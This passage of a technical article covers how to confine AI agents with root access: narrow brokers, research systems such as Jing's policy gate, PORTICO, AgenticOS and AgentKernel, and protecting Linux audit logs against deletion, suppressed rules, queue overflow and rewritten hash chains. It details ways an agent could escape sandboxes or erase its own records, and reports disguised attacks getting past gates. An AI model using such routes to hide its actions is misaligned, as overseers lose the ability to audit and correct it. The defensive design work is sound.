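The usual solution is a broker, like the one in the disk-space example, that performs only a few named actions and independently checks each request before acting. Four research designs from 2026 develop parts of this idea, but only two include experiments.

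### Why unrestricted sudo is not a broker

Pirch and colleagues describe `sudo` as a way for ordinary users to gain extra privileges for a specific task without keeping them, and argue that agents need something similar for their tools. Whether `sudo` really works this way depends on its configuration. These two lines give an account called `agent` very different powers:

```
# Any command, as any user, with no password
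agent  ALL=(ALL) NOPASSWD: ALL

# One command, with exactly these arguments
agent  ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart shop.service
```

Under the first line, `sudo` checks who is making a request but not what the request would do. The agent effectively has root, since it can erase the audit log as well as restart a service.

The second line is much closer to a broker, since it is a list of permitted actions with one entry. It still can't account for circumstances, such as whether the service has failed. The approach also gets riskier as the list grows, because many programs can start other programs. An administrator who lets an agent run a text editor as root to fix one file has often given it a root shell as well.

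Installing software carries a similar risk. A package can contain scripts that the package manager runs as root, so an agent that can install any package can run any code as root. A broker should therefore install only packages that an administrator has approved, from a source the agent can't write to.

Agents may also look for `sudo` rights that nobody meant them to use. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) classifies a check for passwordless `sudo` as privilege escalation of at least medium severity, even if the agent gains nothing. This rule makes sense where a broker exists, because the agent then has no good reason to look for another route.

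### Restarting a single service

Suppose an online shop's payment service has stopped responding. An agent with its own account can read the service's log and decides that a restart would help. With a broker, the restart could work like this:

1. The agent sends a request containing an action, `restart`, and a service name, `shop`. It doesn't send a command.
2. The kernel tells the broker which account opened the connection, so the agent can't pose as someone else.
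3. The broker looks up the account, action and service in a policy file that only root can edit. It then checks that the service really is failing and that the agent hasn't already restarted it three times in the past hour.
4. The broker runs a fixed command from its own policy, without using any text from the agent.
5. It records the request, decision and result in a log that the agent can't change, and tells the agent whether the restart worked.

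Because the agent can only choose from a short list, it can't misdirect the broker as the Tymshare user misdirected the compiler.

Repairs are harder to handle this way, because nobody can list in advance everything a broken server might need. One option is to let the agent diagnose the fault with read-only access and test a repair as root in a virtual machine. A person can then review the change and apply it to the real server. This is slower, and the reviewer has to understand the change, but the agent never has root on the real server.

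### Separating proposal, approval and execution

The broker in the shop example both approves a request and carries it out. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) reports results from a system that divides the work further, following the principle behind NIST's AC-5. In the system, which Jing built as an independent researcher, a planner proposes an action, a policy gate rules on it, an executor performs it if approved, and an auditor periodically reviews the record.

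The gate is an ordinary program with a 17-rule policy file and no language model. It can allow an action, deny it or refer it to a person, and it denies the action if nobody answers in time. An agent can submit a shell command or a "structured intent", which names one operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths. Structured intents are easier to judge because many different shell commands can perform the same operation.

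Each approval covers one exact file and works once. The gate records a hash of the script it approves, and the executor calculates the hash again before running the script. Jing added these rules after tests exposed flaws in earlier versions. One version checked only the description of an action, so an attacker could win approval for a harmless script and then replace it. Two of seven such replacements deleted a decoy file, and none of the seven ran after the fix. Another version accepted approvals that the agent had already used.

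**Workload.** Jing tested the system with 313 cases on one Windows 11 computer. There were 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous operations, 31 attacks on the approval process, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Five of the disguised operations could not have run on any system, so the main results cover the other 117. The table gives the results for five of the eight versions.

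| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 100% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 100% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 100% |
| All four roles, with a file check before execution | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The file check increased the share of blocked attacks from 61.3% to 90.3% among the 31 that targeted the approval process. It made no difference to disguised attacks, which it is not meant to stop.

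Separating the duties still let through almost a third of the disguised attacks. Some wrote a file path in an unusual form, and others used Python instead of the shell. The sandbox stopped most of these because it restricts what a process can do, however the agent wrote the command. Jing acknowledges that it would be misleading to credit the four roles with the whole improvement. An organisation that has neither protection would probably do better to start with the sandbox.

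The 7.7% comes from a simplified model of the sandbox, so Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real one. Five of the 66 attacks that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The two rates are close, but this is only limited reassurance because the model had predicted that five other attacks would take effect.

One of the five attacks that really succeeded deleted a file outside the agent's workspace. The sandbox blocked writes everywhere outside the workspace but blocked deletions only on the same disk volume. This is a serious gap for the audit log, since the design assumes that the agent can't damage the gate, its policy or its records. Jing ran these tests on a relocated copy because the attacks might otherwise have destroyed the gate.

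Jing also tested a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times. By majority vote over each model's five judgments, they permitted 89.8%, 94.9% and 100% of the disguised attacks respectively.

Those figures may understate how well the models would do with a person present. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. A model that obeyed the prompt by asking first therefore scored the same as one that went straight ahead. Jing applied the same rule to the gate, which makes the comparison fairer, but the models judged a smaller sample of cases. Their inconsistency is better evidence against relying on a prompt. Even with the randomness setting at zero, a model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7%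 to 71.3% of the time.

**Task success.** The full system completed 48 of the 54 normal tasks (88.9%). The gate approved the other six, but the sandbox refused them because it allowed writing in fewer directories than the gate did. Allowing the same directories in both should recover some of these tasks. The normal tasks were jobs such as editing files in the workspace and running read-only queries, so the success rate doesn't show how well an agent could administer a server under these rules.

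A check took 4 to 6 milliseconds when the log was empty. Checks slowed as the log grew because the gate searched it for earlier approvals. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Jing rewrote the search, which cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. A few hundred decisions a day would fill 50,000 lines within a month or two, so without an efficient search an administrator might be tempted to shorten the log to speed up the agent.

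The log also lost 31% of its records when eight processes wrote to it at once. Making the processes take turns prevented the losses, but each write then took about four and a half times as long.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Single-use approvals suit a single command, but many jobs involve a series of related steps, such as changing a setting, testing it and changing it again. Giving the agent permission for the whole series is simpler, but the permission may remain after the last step. `sudo` can create the same problem for people, because once a user has typed a password, it usually accepts further commands for several minutes without requiring the password again.

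*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents, which often keep every permission until the task ends. Something the agent reads later, such as a malicious instruction in a file, can then lead it to use a permission it no longer needs. A sandbox whose rules stay the same throughout the session won't prevent this.

Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, checks requests that pass between the model and its tools. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent can use immediately, what it can request later, which events end those later permissions, and what it can never use.

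In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. When it finds that it must change a second file, it asks for access, and the contract allows this. PORTICO gives it a handle, a reference that works only for certain operations on that file during that task. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the options that the model sees. The agent may remember the file's name, but the name no longer gives it access, and PORTICO refuses any attempt to use the old handle.

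Handles are much like Hardy's capabilities with a built-in end, but the agent can't decide when that end comes. PORTICO relies on events such as a passing test that it ran itself, a change of phase in the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. It ignores the model's statements that its subtask is complete or that it needs more time.

Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of cancelling permissions by comparing PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never cancelled them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent then tried to read a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused every time and the other system always allowed it. In six tests of forbidden writes, PORTICO blocked every write and the other system blocked none. With Qwen3-Coder 30B, the main model in the study, the results were the same in six cases that covered file changes, Git and network connections.

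These results confirm that the software works as designed, but they are unsurprising, since a system that cancels handles should reject cancelled ones. The effect on ordinary work was less predictable. In 37 coding tasks with five attempts at each, agents using PORTICO completed 161 of 185 attempts (87%), compared with 180 (97%) for agents with a fixed list of permitted tools. With a version of PORTICO that couldn't grant extra permissions during a task, agents completed only 21%.

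In further tests on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a system that kept permissions for the whole task succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early and gave the agent no way to get it back.

PORTICO allowed no forbidden actions in the main tests. The tests used the same contracts to set the rules and to score the results, so they show that PORTICO enforced the contracts but not whether the contracts were right.

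None of these tests involved root, but the method could also work on the shop's server. The broker could accept restart requests only while an alert about the payment service was open, and stop accepting them once its own health check succeeded.

### AgenticOS: an agent without a general shell

A coding agent under PORTICO still works on an ordinary operating system, where a process can combine basic operations into almost any behaviour. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tencent, propose removing those operations in *AgenticOS*. Their agent would have no general shell and could not start arbitrary programs, open its own network connections or load new code.

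Permissions would come from a manifest that lists the task's inputs, outputs, network addresses and tools, and the points where a person must confirm an action. A program called Weaver would read the manifest and build an environment containing only the functions the manifest requires. If the manifest didn't include network access, an attacker who took over the agent would have no network functions to call.

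The functions are narrower than system calls. For example, `RunUnitTest` runs a test, and `FetchJSON` retrieves structured data from an approved address. Another component, the Logic Shutter, would check each call against the manifest and record it. A gateway would carry out approved actions that affect the outside world, using passwords and keys that the agent never receives. A small kernel underneath would isolate agents from one another and from everything else.

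The proposed list contains no function for restarting a service or installing software on a server. A developer would have to add one as a "Skill". Weaver would check the code for forbidden operations, and the Skill would also need tests, a signature and registration. An agent could help write a Skill but couldn't add one to a running system. A Skill for restarting the payment service would be much the same as the broker in the shop example.

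Existing software wouldn't run unmodified in this environment, a serious drawback for an administrator whose tools all expect a normal operating system. Zhao and colleagues suggest moving suitable functions over gradually. They call AgenticOS a conceptual architecture and report no measurements. Their claim that it would remove the usual escape routes through system calls is therefore still a prediction, and depends on the small kernel, the Logic Shutter and Weaver all working correctly.

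### AgentKernel: checks around ordinary tools

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the existing operating system and adding a layer of checks around the agent. The agent would reach models, tools and stored data only through three adapters that this layer controls. AgentKernel also covers agents' identities, incoming text and long-term memory, but its control over tools is most relevant to administrative work.

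Several parties can set permissions for a tool, and AgentKernel allows only what all of them permit. In the shop, the developer's rules might let the agent restart any service. The operator's rules might cover only the payment and mail services, while the rules for the current task cover the payment service and its settings file. The agent could then restart the payment service and do nothing else.

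Before each tool starts, AgentKernel would convert the result into a list of permitted files and network addresses. It would enforce the list with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. The limits would also apply to any process the tool starts, and AgentKernel would pause a process that broke them. Afterwards, it would compare a record of what happened with the agent's plan. This could reveal an unplanned step, or one the agent claimed to have taken but hadn't.

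Administrators could adopt AgentKernel much more easily than AgenticOS because ordinary tools would still work. But AgentKernel has more to enforce, since a tool can attempt any system call and the forbidden ones have to be blocked. If the agent can reach a tool another way, such as with an old password in a settings file, AgentKernel won't detect what it does there. Zou and colleagues make whoever installs the system responsible for closing off such access.

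The design can also consult a language model about ambiguous actions. Everyone then has to trust the model's decisions, even though an attacker may be able to mislead it. Fixed rules and kernel limits would still apply and should contain some of the damage from a bad decision.

Zou and colleagues say their design guarantees that no process can use a tool that is not on its list. They give an argument for this guarantee but have not yet published a formal proof or measurements of speed and security, so it remains a design goal.

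### When the declaration is wrong

All four designs rely on someone to specify correctly what the agent may do. Suppose the shop's operator copies a list of permitted services from another server and doesn't notice that it includes the audit service. The agent could then interrupt the log with a permitted request.

Santos-Grueiro tested mistakes of this kind by changing the contract for the timeout task. When the contract omitted the second file, the agent couldn't finish. When the contract made that file available from the start, PORTICO had no temporary permission to cancel. When the contract allowed access to a file of notes that should have been off limits, PORTICO enforced the contract as written and permitted the violation.

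Jing's gate would do the same with a mistake in its policy file. The gate's file check deals with a different problem, in which the agent describes one script and submits another.

AgentKernel offers the best protection against a single mistake. If the operator wrongly allows the agent to restart the audit service but the developer's rules don't, the agent still can't restart it. This protection fails if everyone copied the same list. One overly strict list can also block legitimate work, although for root access that is usually the safer error.

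In AgenticOS, the agent submits the manifest before it starts, but the security analysis assumes that manifests come from a trusted source. The design does not resolve this conflict, so someone other than the agent would have to review each manifest.

Zhao and colleagues call a mismatch between what an agent declares and what it is trying to do "intent drift". They accept that no program can reliably work out the purpose of arbitrary code. Their proposed defences include rejecting unrecognised calls, limiting high-risk agents to a restricted programming language, and requiring human confirmation for actions with outside effects. An agent that declared a data analysis without network access could not scan a network. But if it gave a plausible reason for network access and a reviewer agreed, AgenticOS would supply the network functions.

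### When each step is permitted

A correct list of permissions can still allow harm if the agent combines them. Suppose the agent may edit the payment service's settings to adjust its performance, and may restart the service to apply the changes. Each permission is reasonable by itself. But some services run a program specified in their settings. If the payment service does this as root, the agent can use the two permissions together to run its own program as root.

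Jing's gate checks actions one at a time. The description of the 313 cases doesn't include a category for actions that are harmful only in combination, so the 7.7% probably provides little evidence about this risk.

Revoking permissions wouldn't solve the problem either. PORTICO could revoke the permission to edit before granting the permission to restart, but the edited file would still be there when the service restarted.

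AgentKernel's limits might not reach a harmful program that runs as a service. The limits apply to a tool and the processes it starts, but on most Linux systems a restart command goes through a separate service manager, which starts the service, so the service would run outside those limits. Comparing the agent's plan with the record of its actions might not help either, because the agent would have carried out exactly the steps it planned.

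Zhao and colleagues pay the most attention to combinations of calls. In their example, an agent retrieves data, has a model summarise it, writes the summary to a document and uploads the document. Each call is legitimate, but together they could send confidential information outside the organisation. AgenticOS would label the data with its source and keep the label through every step, so that it could block the upload or ask a person. Weaver would also look for paths from sensitive inputs to outside destinations before the agent ran.

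Labels are well suited to preventing leaks, but the danger with the payment service is different. A label would have to mark the settings file as the agent's work, and the system would have to check for that label before restarting the service. Nobody has measured how many harmful combinations of actions such labels would catch, or how much legitimate work they would block.

For the shop, a simpler solution is to combine the two steps into one brokered action. The agent would propose new values for a few harmless settings, such as a timeout or a memory limit. The broker would check the values, write the file itself and restart the service. The agent would have no write access to the file, so it couldn't add the name of a program. The service should also run under its own limited account, so that a mistake in the broker's check doesn't give the agent root.

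This works only if someone notices the dangerous combination first. A reviewer has 45 pairs to consider with ten permitted actions and 1,225 with fifty, not counting longer sequences, so a broker's list needs to stay short enough for a person to check.

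## Protecting log retention on a Linux machine

A broker can keep an agent from restarting the audit service, but the log can lose records in many other ways. The agent might fill the disk, generate so many records that they displace older ones, or change how many log files the machine keeps. Each record passes from the kernel to a background program, then to a file and perhaps to another machine. The agent needs a different permission to interfere at each point, and sometimes needs none.

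### The rule that creates a record

When the agent deletes an old build file to free disk space, the kernel records the deletion only if an audit rule covers it. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* includes a rule that records each time an ordinary user deletes or renames a file. One action usually produces several records. In another of Red Hat's examples, a user's attempt to read a protected file produces four records, covering the system call and its result, the working directory, the file, and the full command line.

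Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that records at this level can't show what the agent was trying to do when it made a system call, so an investigator still needs the harness's transcript.

The records also contain a login ID, which identifies the account that first logged in. Processes inherit this ID and keep it even if they switch to another account. If an agent in Ana's session became root through `sudo`, its records would still have Ana's login ID. But an agent started by a background service may have no login ID, and Red Hat's deletion rule is written to skip processes without one. An administrator who copied that rule could miss every file the agent deleted, so the agent's account needs its own rule.

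Changing the audit rules requires the Linux capability CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL, which the Linux manual lists among root's traditional powers. According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual for the program that manages these rules, a rule can also suppress records, and the first matching rule applies. An agent with this capability could therefore hide one program's activity by placing a suppressing rule ahead of the original one. The original rule would stay in the list, and the rest of the log would look normal.

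An agent should run without this capability, as it does in OpenShell. The administrator can also lock the rules until the machine restarts, by ending the rule files like this:

```
# /etc/audit/rules.d/99-finalize.rules

# Stop processes from changing a login ID once it is set
--loginuid-immutable

# Lock the audit rules until the next restart
-e 2
```

The kernel then refuses any change to the rules and records the attempt. The login ID setting can cause problems in some containers, so it needs testing first.

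Locking the audit configuration doesn't stop root from editing the rule files and restarting the machine. Tenable's *Ensure the audit configuration is immutable* justifies the lock by arguing that users would probably notice a restart. They are less likely to notice on a server where an agent installs updates, because restarts are routine there. The agent should have no write access to the rule files and should request restarts through a broker, which can first compare those files with an approved copy.

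Locking the audit configuration may not preserve every rule. Red Hat's *Why are audit watch rules removed when the immutable flag is set?* describes a machine that lost rules for particular files while its configuration was locked. The log entries for the removals contain no login ID, so the removals probably didn't come directly from someone's login session. Administrators should check the list of active rules as well as the lock.

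### The queue and the audit daemon

The kernel puts each new record in a queue. The audit daemon, `auditd`, a background program, reads the queue and writes the records to disk.

The kernel's audit queue fills up if records arrive faster than `auditd` can read them. The default limit is 64 entries, although an example in SUSE's *Understanding Linux Audit* uses 8,192. When the queue is full, the kernel waits up to a minute by default. If there is still no room, it can discard records silently, log a warning (the default), or halt the machine.

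A process needs no special permission to fill the audit queue. An agent that compiles a large program may start thousands of processes, and a broad set of rules could produce records for all of them. Halting the machine when the queue overflows prevents further unrecorded activity, but it lets any sufficiently busy process take the server down. SUSE warns that such a halt doesn't save the latest records to disk. For most servers that run agents, a larger queue and narrower rules are a better start. The kernel counts lost records, so a monitoring program on another machine can raise an alarm when the count goes up.

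Stopping `auditd` requires root, or access to a service that will stop it on request. But `auditd` can keep running without saving anything, because one of its settings turns off writing to disk. A monitor should therefore check both that the program is running and that new records are arriving.

Even after `auditd` writes a record, it may be only in memory for a short time. Red Hat recommends forcing records onto the disk after every hundred, which keeps the system fast, but a sudden crash could lose about a hundred records. *auditd.conf(5)* (Grubb, 2025), the manual for the daemon's settings, recommends slower options that update the file on disk with every write for systems where the audit trail is essential.

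### Append-only files

The log is normally in `/var/log/audit`, and root owns the files. On Unix, deleting a file requires write permission on its directory, so the directory needs as much protection as the files. An agent running under a separate account without Linux capabilities can't change either. A check inside the agent's own software would be much weaker. Pirch and colleagues studied four agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all of them enforced file access restrictions at the same privilege level at which they processed input.

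Linux can also mark a file as append-only. Processes can then add to the end of the file but can't overwrite, shorten, rename or delete it. This applies even to root until someone removes the mark, which requires the CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE capability. The mark is therefore useful against a clean-up program that can bypass file permissions but lacks this capability. A process with full root access can remove the mark, or change the data on the disk without going through the file system.

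Append-only files don't work well with log rotation. When the current file reaches its size limit, `auditd` renames it, starts a new one and renumbers the older files. The kernel doesn't allow a file marked append-only to be renamed. If a script removed the mark before each rotation, that script could also delete the log. It is more practical to copy finished files to an archive directory and protect the copies there.

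### How long the records last

When `auditd` has a fixed amount of space, it deletes the oldest file to make room for new records. The time it retains them is:

```
time retained = storage / (records per second × record size)
```

A 40 MB log holds 80,000 records of 500 bytes each. That covers about 22 hours at one record a second, or about 27 minutes at fifty. An agent that ran for an hour at the higher rate would displace the records of how it started, even if it had no permission to access the log.

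| Storage | At 1 record a second | At 50 records a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MB | 17 hours | 20 minutes |
| 40 MB | 22 hours | 27 minutes |
| 16 GB | 1 year | 1 week |
| 800 GB | 51 years | 1 year |

The log size limits usually come from a settings file supplied with the Linux distribution. SUSE's has five files of 6 MB, or 30 MB in total. *linux audit审计(3)*, a personal blog post, reproduces one with five files of 8 MB, which would give 40 MB. The 40 MB figure is not a default in the daemon's manual, *auditd.conf(5)*, which gives no default file size and lists the default number of files as zero, meaning no rotation. An administrator has to check the settings file on the machine itself.

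In Red Hat's example, one action produces four records that total about 770 bytes. At one such action a second, 40 MB would last about 14 hours. Longer file names and commands make records larger, which would shorten that time.

Datadog's *Configure auditd Number of Logs Retained* recommends keeping five log files on general-purpose systems, but says total storage must be enough for the required retention period. Five files may not be enough for a company that has to keep a year of records.

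A repair that stops audit logs from filling a disk can easily destroy retention. *System Halt Caused by Audit Logs Consuming Drive Space*, from the Linux distribution openEuler, describes a machine set to keep five log files of 6 MB each. Another setting, `keep_logs`, made `auditd` ignore the limit on the number of files, so the machine accumulated more than 970 files covering at least 26 days. When space ran low, `auditd` shut the machine down, as its settings required. Each file took about 42 minutes to fill, so enforcing the five-file limit would have kept only about three and a half hours of records.

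openEuler recommends going back to rotation. This would prevent another shutdown, but it would also reduce the log from almost four weeks to about three and a half hours. openEuler gives no warning about that. An agent asked to stop the shutdowns could find this advice, follow it exactly and report success.

Rotating files by date makes the retention period easier to see. According to Ubuntu's manual, seven daily files keep the last seven days of records, however large the files are. But a busy week can then fill the disk, so the administrator still has to calculate how much space the logs need.

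### Disk space, quotas and alerts

Datadog's *Configure auditd max_log_file_action Upon Reaching Maximum Log Size* recommends rotating logs to reduce the risk of running out of space, except on systems that must never discard log data. For those systems, Red Hat recommends `keep_logs` and a separate disk partition for the log. On a shared partition, an agent could use up the log's space just by downloading a large dataset.

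What happens next depends on another setting. Under SUSE's defaults, `auditd` stops writing when space runs low and the machine carries on without a log. A strict configuration warns someone first, then restricts or stops the machine:

```
# Part of /etc/audit/auditd.conf

# This directory has its own partition
log_file = /var/log/audit/audit.log

# Start a new file at 50 MiB and keep the old ones
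max_log_file = 50
max_log_file_action = keep_logs

# Send a warning to someone outside this machine
action_mail_acct = security@example.com
space_left = 25%
space_left_action = email

# Then allow access only from the console
admin_space_left = 10%
admin_space_left_action = single

# Shut down if no space remains
disk_full_action = halt
```

By default, the warning goes to root's mailbox, which is often on the same machine. An agent with root access could delete it there, and on many servers nobody reads that mailbox.

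The thresholds also have to leave enough time to act. SUSE's example of stricter settings sends an email when 75 MB remains and puts the machine in single-user mode at 50 MB. If the machine logs fifty 500-byte records a second, the administrator would have about 17 minutes after the email to free up space. Percentages work better on a large partition, provided someone checks how many hours of logging they represent.

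A disk quota limits how much space one account can use. If the log has to share a partition, a quota on the agent's account stops the agent from filling that partition with its own files. However, the quota doesn't count the audit records that the agent's actions produce, because root owns them. Limiting those records requires narrower audit rules or a limit on how much work the agent can do at once.

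This configuration never deletes old files, so another program has to move them to an archive. That program needs permission to remove files from the log directory. It should confirm that each copy is complete before removing the original, and the agent must not be able to edit the program's script or settings.

The strict settings also let an agent take the server out of service by generating too many records. A bank might accept this because it can't allow unrecorded activity. An online shop might prefer to suspend the agent when the first warning arrives and leave everything else running. Suspending the agent usually makes more sense than stopping the whole machine, since the agent is often the easiest thing to pause.

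### The copy on another machine

`auditd` can pass records to a plug-in that sends them to a log server. Root on the first machine can turn off the plug-in, but the copies already sent are safe as long as the two machines have different administrators and credentials. If one key gives root access to both machines, an agent that finds the key can delete both copies.

The remote copy may be incomplete even without tampering. In the version that SUSE describes, `auditd` may by default discard records meant for other programs when their queue is full, although it still writes them to disk. The current version queues up to 2,000 events by default and loses new ones if the queue overflows. Administrators should compare the remote copy with the local one from time to time, and can enlarge the queue if records are missing.

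When the server receives nothing, the first machine may have had nothing to send, or someone may have cut it off. *auditd.conf(5)* describes a check, off by default, for clients that have sent nothing for a set time. If each machine sends a regular signal, the server, or a monitor connected to it, can raise an alarm when a signal is late.

An agent that can reach the server could also send it false records. The server can require connections to come from a low-numbered network port, which ordinary processes can't normally use. The connection is unencrypted by default, but Kerberos, an authentication system, can encrypt it and verify the sender. Even with these protections, an agent with root on the audited machine could still send false records under that machine's identity.

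The server needs its own retention calculation. Ten machines that each send five records a second will send it fifty a second in total. With 40 MB of storage, the server will keep each record for about 27 minutes, which may be less time than the machines keep their own copies. A busy agent on one machine can also shorten the history that the server keeps for the other nine. The server should therefore divide its storage among the machines or have enough for all of them at their busiest.

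### Separate permissions for retention

An organisation that treats "access to the log" as a single permission will miss some of the ways to lose evidence. The main ones need different protections:

| Loss of evidence | What makes it possible | How to withhold it from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a record | Write access to the log directory, or power to bypass file permissions | A separate account with no capabilities |
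| Shortening the retention period | Write access to the settings of `auditd` or an archiving program | Settings files that root owns, checked against an approved copy |
| Reducing storage | Power to fill, shrink or detach the log's partition | A dedicated partition and no control over disks |
| Turning off a rule | CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL, or access to the rule files and a restart | No capabilities, locked rules and restarts through a broker |

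Locking the audit rules doesn't protect the retention settings. The daemon can reload those settings from their file while it runs, so root could reduce the number of log files `auditd` keeps even with the rules locked.

Reducing that number may not delete any logs immediately. According to *auditd.conf(5)*, `auditd` removes excess files only when it starts or when a settings change makes it check disk space. A monitor may therefore have time to detect the edit and restore the old value. An audit rule for changes to the settings file would also record who made the edit, and a remote copy would preserve that record if the local one were lost.

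Turning off an audit rule lengthens retention, because fewer records arrive each second and the log can keep each one longer. A report that measures only the age of the oldest record would show this as an improvement. An administrator should also compare the active rules with the approved list and investigate any sharp drop from the usual number of records.

Some retention changes are safe enough to offer through a broker. For example, the broker could let an agent add storage or lengthen the retention period, up to a limit, but not reduce either one. The limit matters because a longer period can fill the disk, and privacy law may require the organisation to delete the records eventually.

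### Write-once storage with a retention lock

The administrator of a log server can still delete its records. Write-once storage prevents this by accepting new records but blocking changes and deletions until a set date. The rule that enforces the date is called a retention lock. NIST's write-once control requires special hardware, but some storage services provide a similar lock in software.

The protection depends on who can remove the lock. Amazon's S3 storage service has two lock modes. In governance mode, an account with a special permission can remove the lock early. In compliance mode, no user, including the customer's most powerful account, can shorten the retention period or delete a locked record, though an authorised user can extend the period. The customer could still close the account, and Amazon controls the underlying machines. An operator who gives an agent full administrator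 rights in a cloud account should assume that the agent can remove a governance lock.

The audited machine needs permission only to add records. The storage service should set the retention period, because if the machine could set it, the period could be as short as a day. The account that pays for and controls the storage should be separate from the one the agent works in.

A retention lock protects only the records that have reached the locked storage. If a machine uploads its log once a night, an agent with root has most of a day to change the local copy before the upload. Sending records every few minutes shortens that time.

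Mistakes in compliance mode can be expensive. If someone enters ten years instead of one, the organisation has to store the records for ten years. Testing with a retention period of a few days makes sense before locking real records for a year.

### Privacy and deletion duties

Audit records often contain personal data. They show who logged in and when, and file names and commands can include customers' names or email addresses. Agents may add more, because a model can put details from a request directly into a command, and the kernel may record the full command line. Passwords can enter the log the same way.

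The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions that include data the law requires an organisation to keep. An organisation may therefore be entitled to refuse to erase part of a security log during the required period, but it has a weaker case if an incorrectly set lock keeps the same records for another nine years.

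The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to collect less personal data. An administrator can write rules for sensitive files and privileged actions without recording every command. Developers can also have agents pass customer details through protected files or standard input, which don't appear on the command line. Removing details from a record once it is logged is much harder, and would break a hash chain, which links records so that later changes can be detected.

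Another approach is to replace each name with a code and keep the list matching codes to names elsewhere. When the organisation no longer needs to identify someone, it deletes that person's entry from the list. The remaining records may still identify the person through other details, such as an unusual file name, so deleting the entry doesn't always satisfy a duty to erase.

An organisation can also encrypt each person's details with a separate key before putting them in locked storage. Destroying that key makes the details unreadable, even though the encrypted record stays in storage until its retention period ends. Whether this counts as erasure depends partly on the strength of the encryption and on whether any copy of the key survives.

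Both methods create a new way to destroy evidence, because an agent that can delete the list of names or the encryption keys can make records useless without touching the log or its retention lock. The list and the keys therefore need the same protection as the log. NIST's rule that two people must approve the deletion of audit records would be sensible for them too.

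## Detecting altered records: the PunkGo kernel and Agent Flight Recorder

An agent with root access may rewrite the log on its own machine before the latest records are copied to another machine. A tamper-evident log is designed to expose such changes when someone checks it. Two systems from 2026, PunkGo and Agent Flight Recorder, keep such logs for AI agents. Both combine cryptographic methods that long predate AI agents.

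### A chain of three entries

To add an entry to a hash chain, the writer applies a hash function to the new event and the previous entry's hash. The resulting hash therefore depends on every earlier event.

Real hashes are too long for a worked example, so suppose a log uses a toy formula that multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds 7 times the number in the new event, and keeps the last three digits. An agent deletes 12 files, then 340, then 5. The first event has no previous hash, so its hash is 7 × 12, or 084. The second is 3 × 84 + 7 × 340 = 2,632, which gives 632. The third is 3 × 632 + 7 × 5 = 1,931, which gives 931.

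Someone then changes 340 to 3 to hide the large deletion. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets these results:

| Entry | Event in the altered log | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted 12 files | 084 | 084 |
| 2 | Deleted 3 files (originally 340) | 632 | 273 |
| 3 | Deleted 5 files | 931 | 854 |

The mismatch starts at the second entry. If the intruder had also replaced 632 with 273, the third entry would still have revealed the change.

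The toy formula would be useless in practice because 1,340 files would give the same hash as 340. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

### Rebuilding the whole chain

Because the formula isn't secret, whoever controls the program that writes the log can change the second entry and then recalculate every hash after it. The stored hashes would become 084, 273 and 854, and an auditor who had only that log would find nothing wrong.

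But the last hash is now 854 instead of 931. If someone had kept a copy of 931 where the intruder couldn't change it, comparing the two would reveal the fraud. Storing a hash outside the machine is called anchoring. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, lets operators retrieve the latest hash and put it in write-once storage. According to its description, only an outside copy can reveal that a privileged user has rewritten the whole log.

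An anchor is tiny because one hash covers all the entries before it, but it can't restore what the intruder changed. An investigator would learn that the log had been altered, but not that the agent had deleted 340 files, so a full copy on another machine is still worth keeping.

*aiAuthZ* also lets an operator erase personal data without breaking the chain. The hashes cover a digest of each request's contents, not the encrypted contents, so the operator can clear the contents when their retention period ends and still verify that the request happened and what the system decided.

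### Keys that the machine erases

A machine that is often offline can't anchor its log every minute. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed protecting the older entries with a key that keeps changing:

1. Before logging starts, the machine and a trusted second machine agree on a secret key.
2. For each entry, the first machine uses the current key to calculate a code that authenticates the latest hash in the chain. Nobody can produce a valid code without that key.
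3. The machine hashes the key to make the next one, then permanently erases the old one.

A hash is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501, and can't use it to forge entry 200. The trusted machine has the first key, so it can calculate all the later ones and check the whole log. The intruder can delete old entries but can't replace them, and the trusted machine will notice the gap the next time the two machines communicate. Cryptographers call this protection forward integrity.

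If an agent gains root halfway through a task, this method can preserve the record of what it did beforehand. The last entry before that point is vulnerable if the agent gains root before the machine changes the key. After that, the agent can make the machine write anything in the log. An agent that starts in a root session could take the key immediately, so the method can't reliably protect any of that agent's records.

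Schneier and Kelsey considered their method useful only where the machine lacks a fast, reliable and secure connection for sending every log entry elsewhere. Most servers that run agents have such a connection, so remote logging is usually simpler.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to work through every entry between it and a hash the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by combining hashes in pairs. In this tree, A, B, C and D are the hashes of four log entries, and H is the hash function:

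```
              root = H(AB, CD)
             /                \
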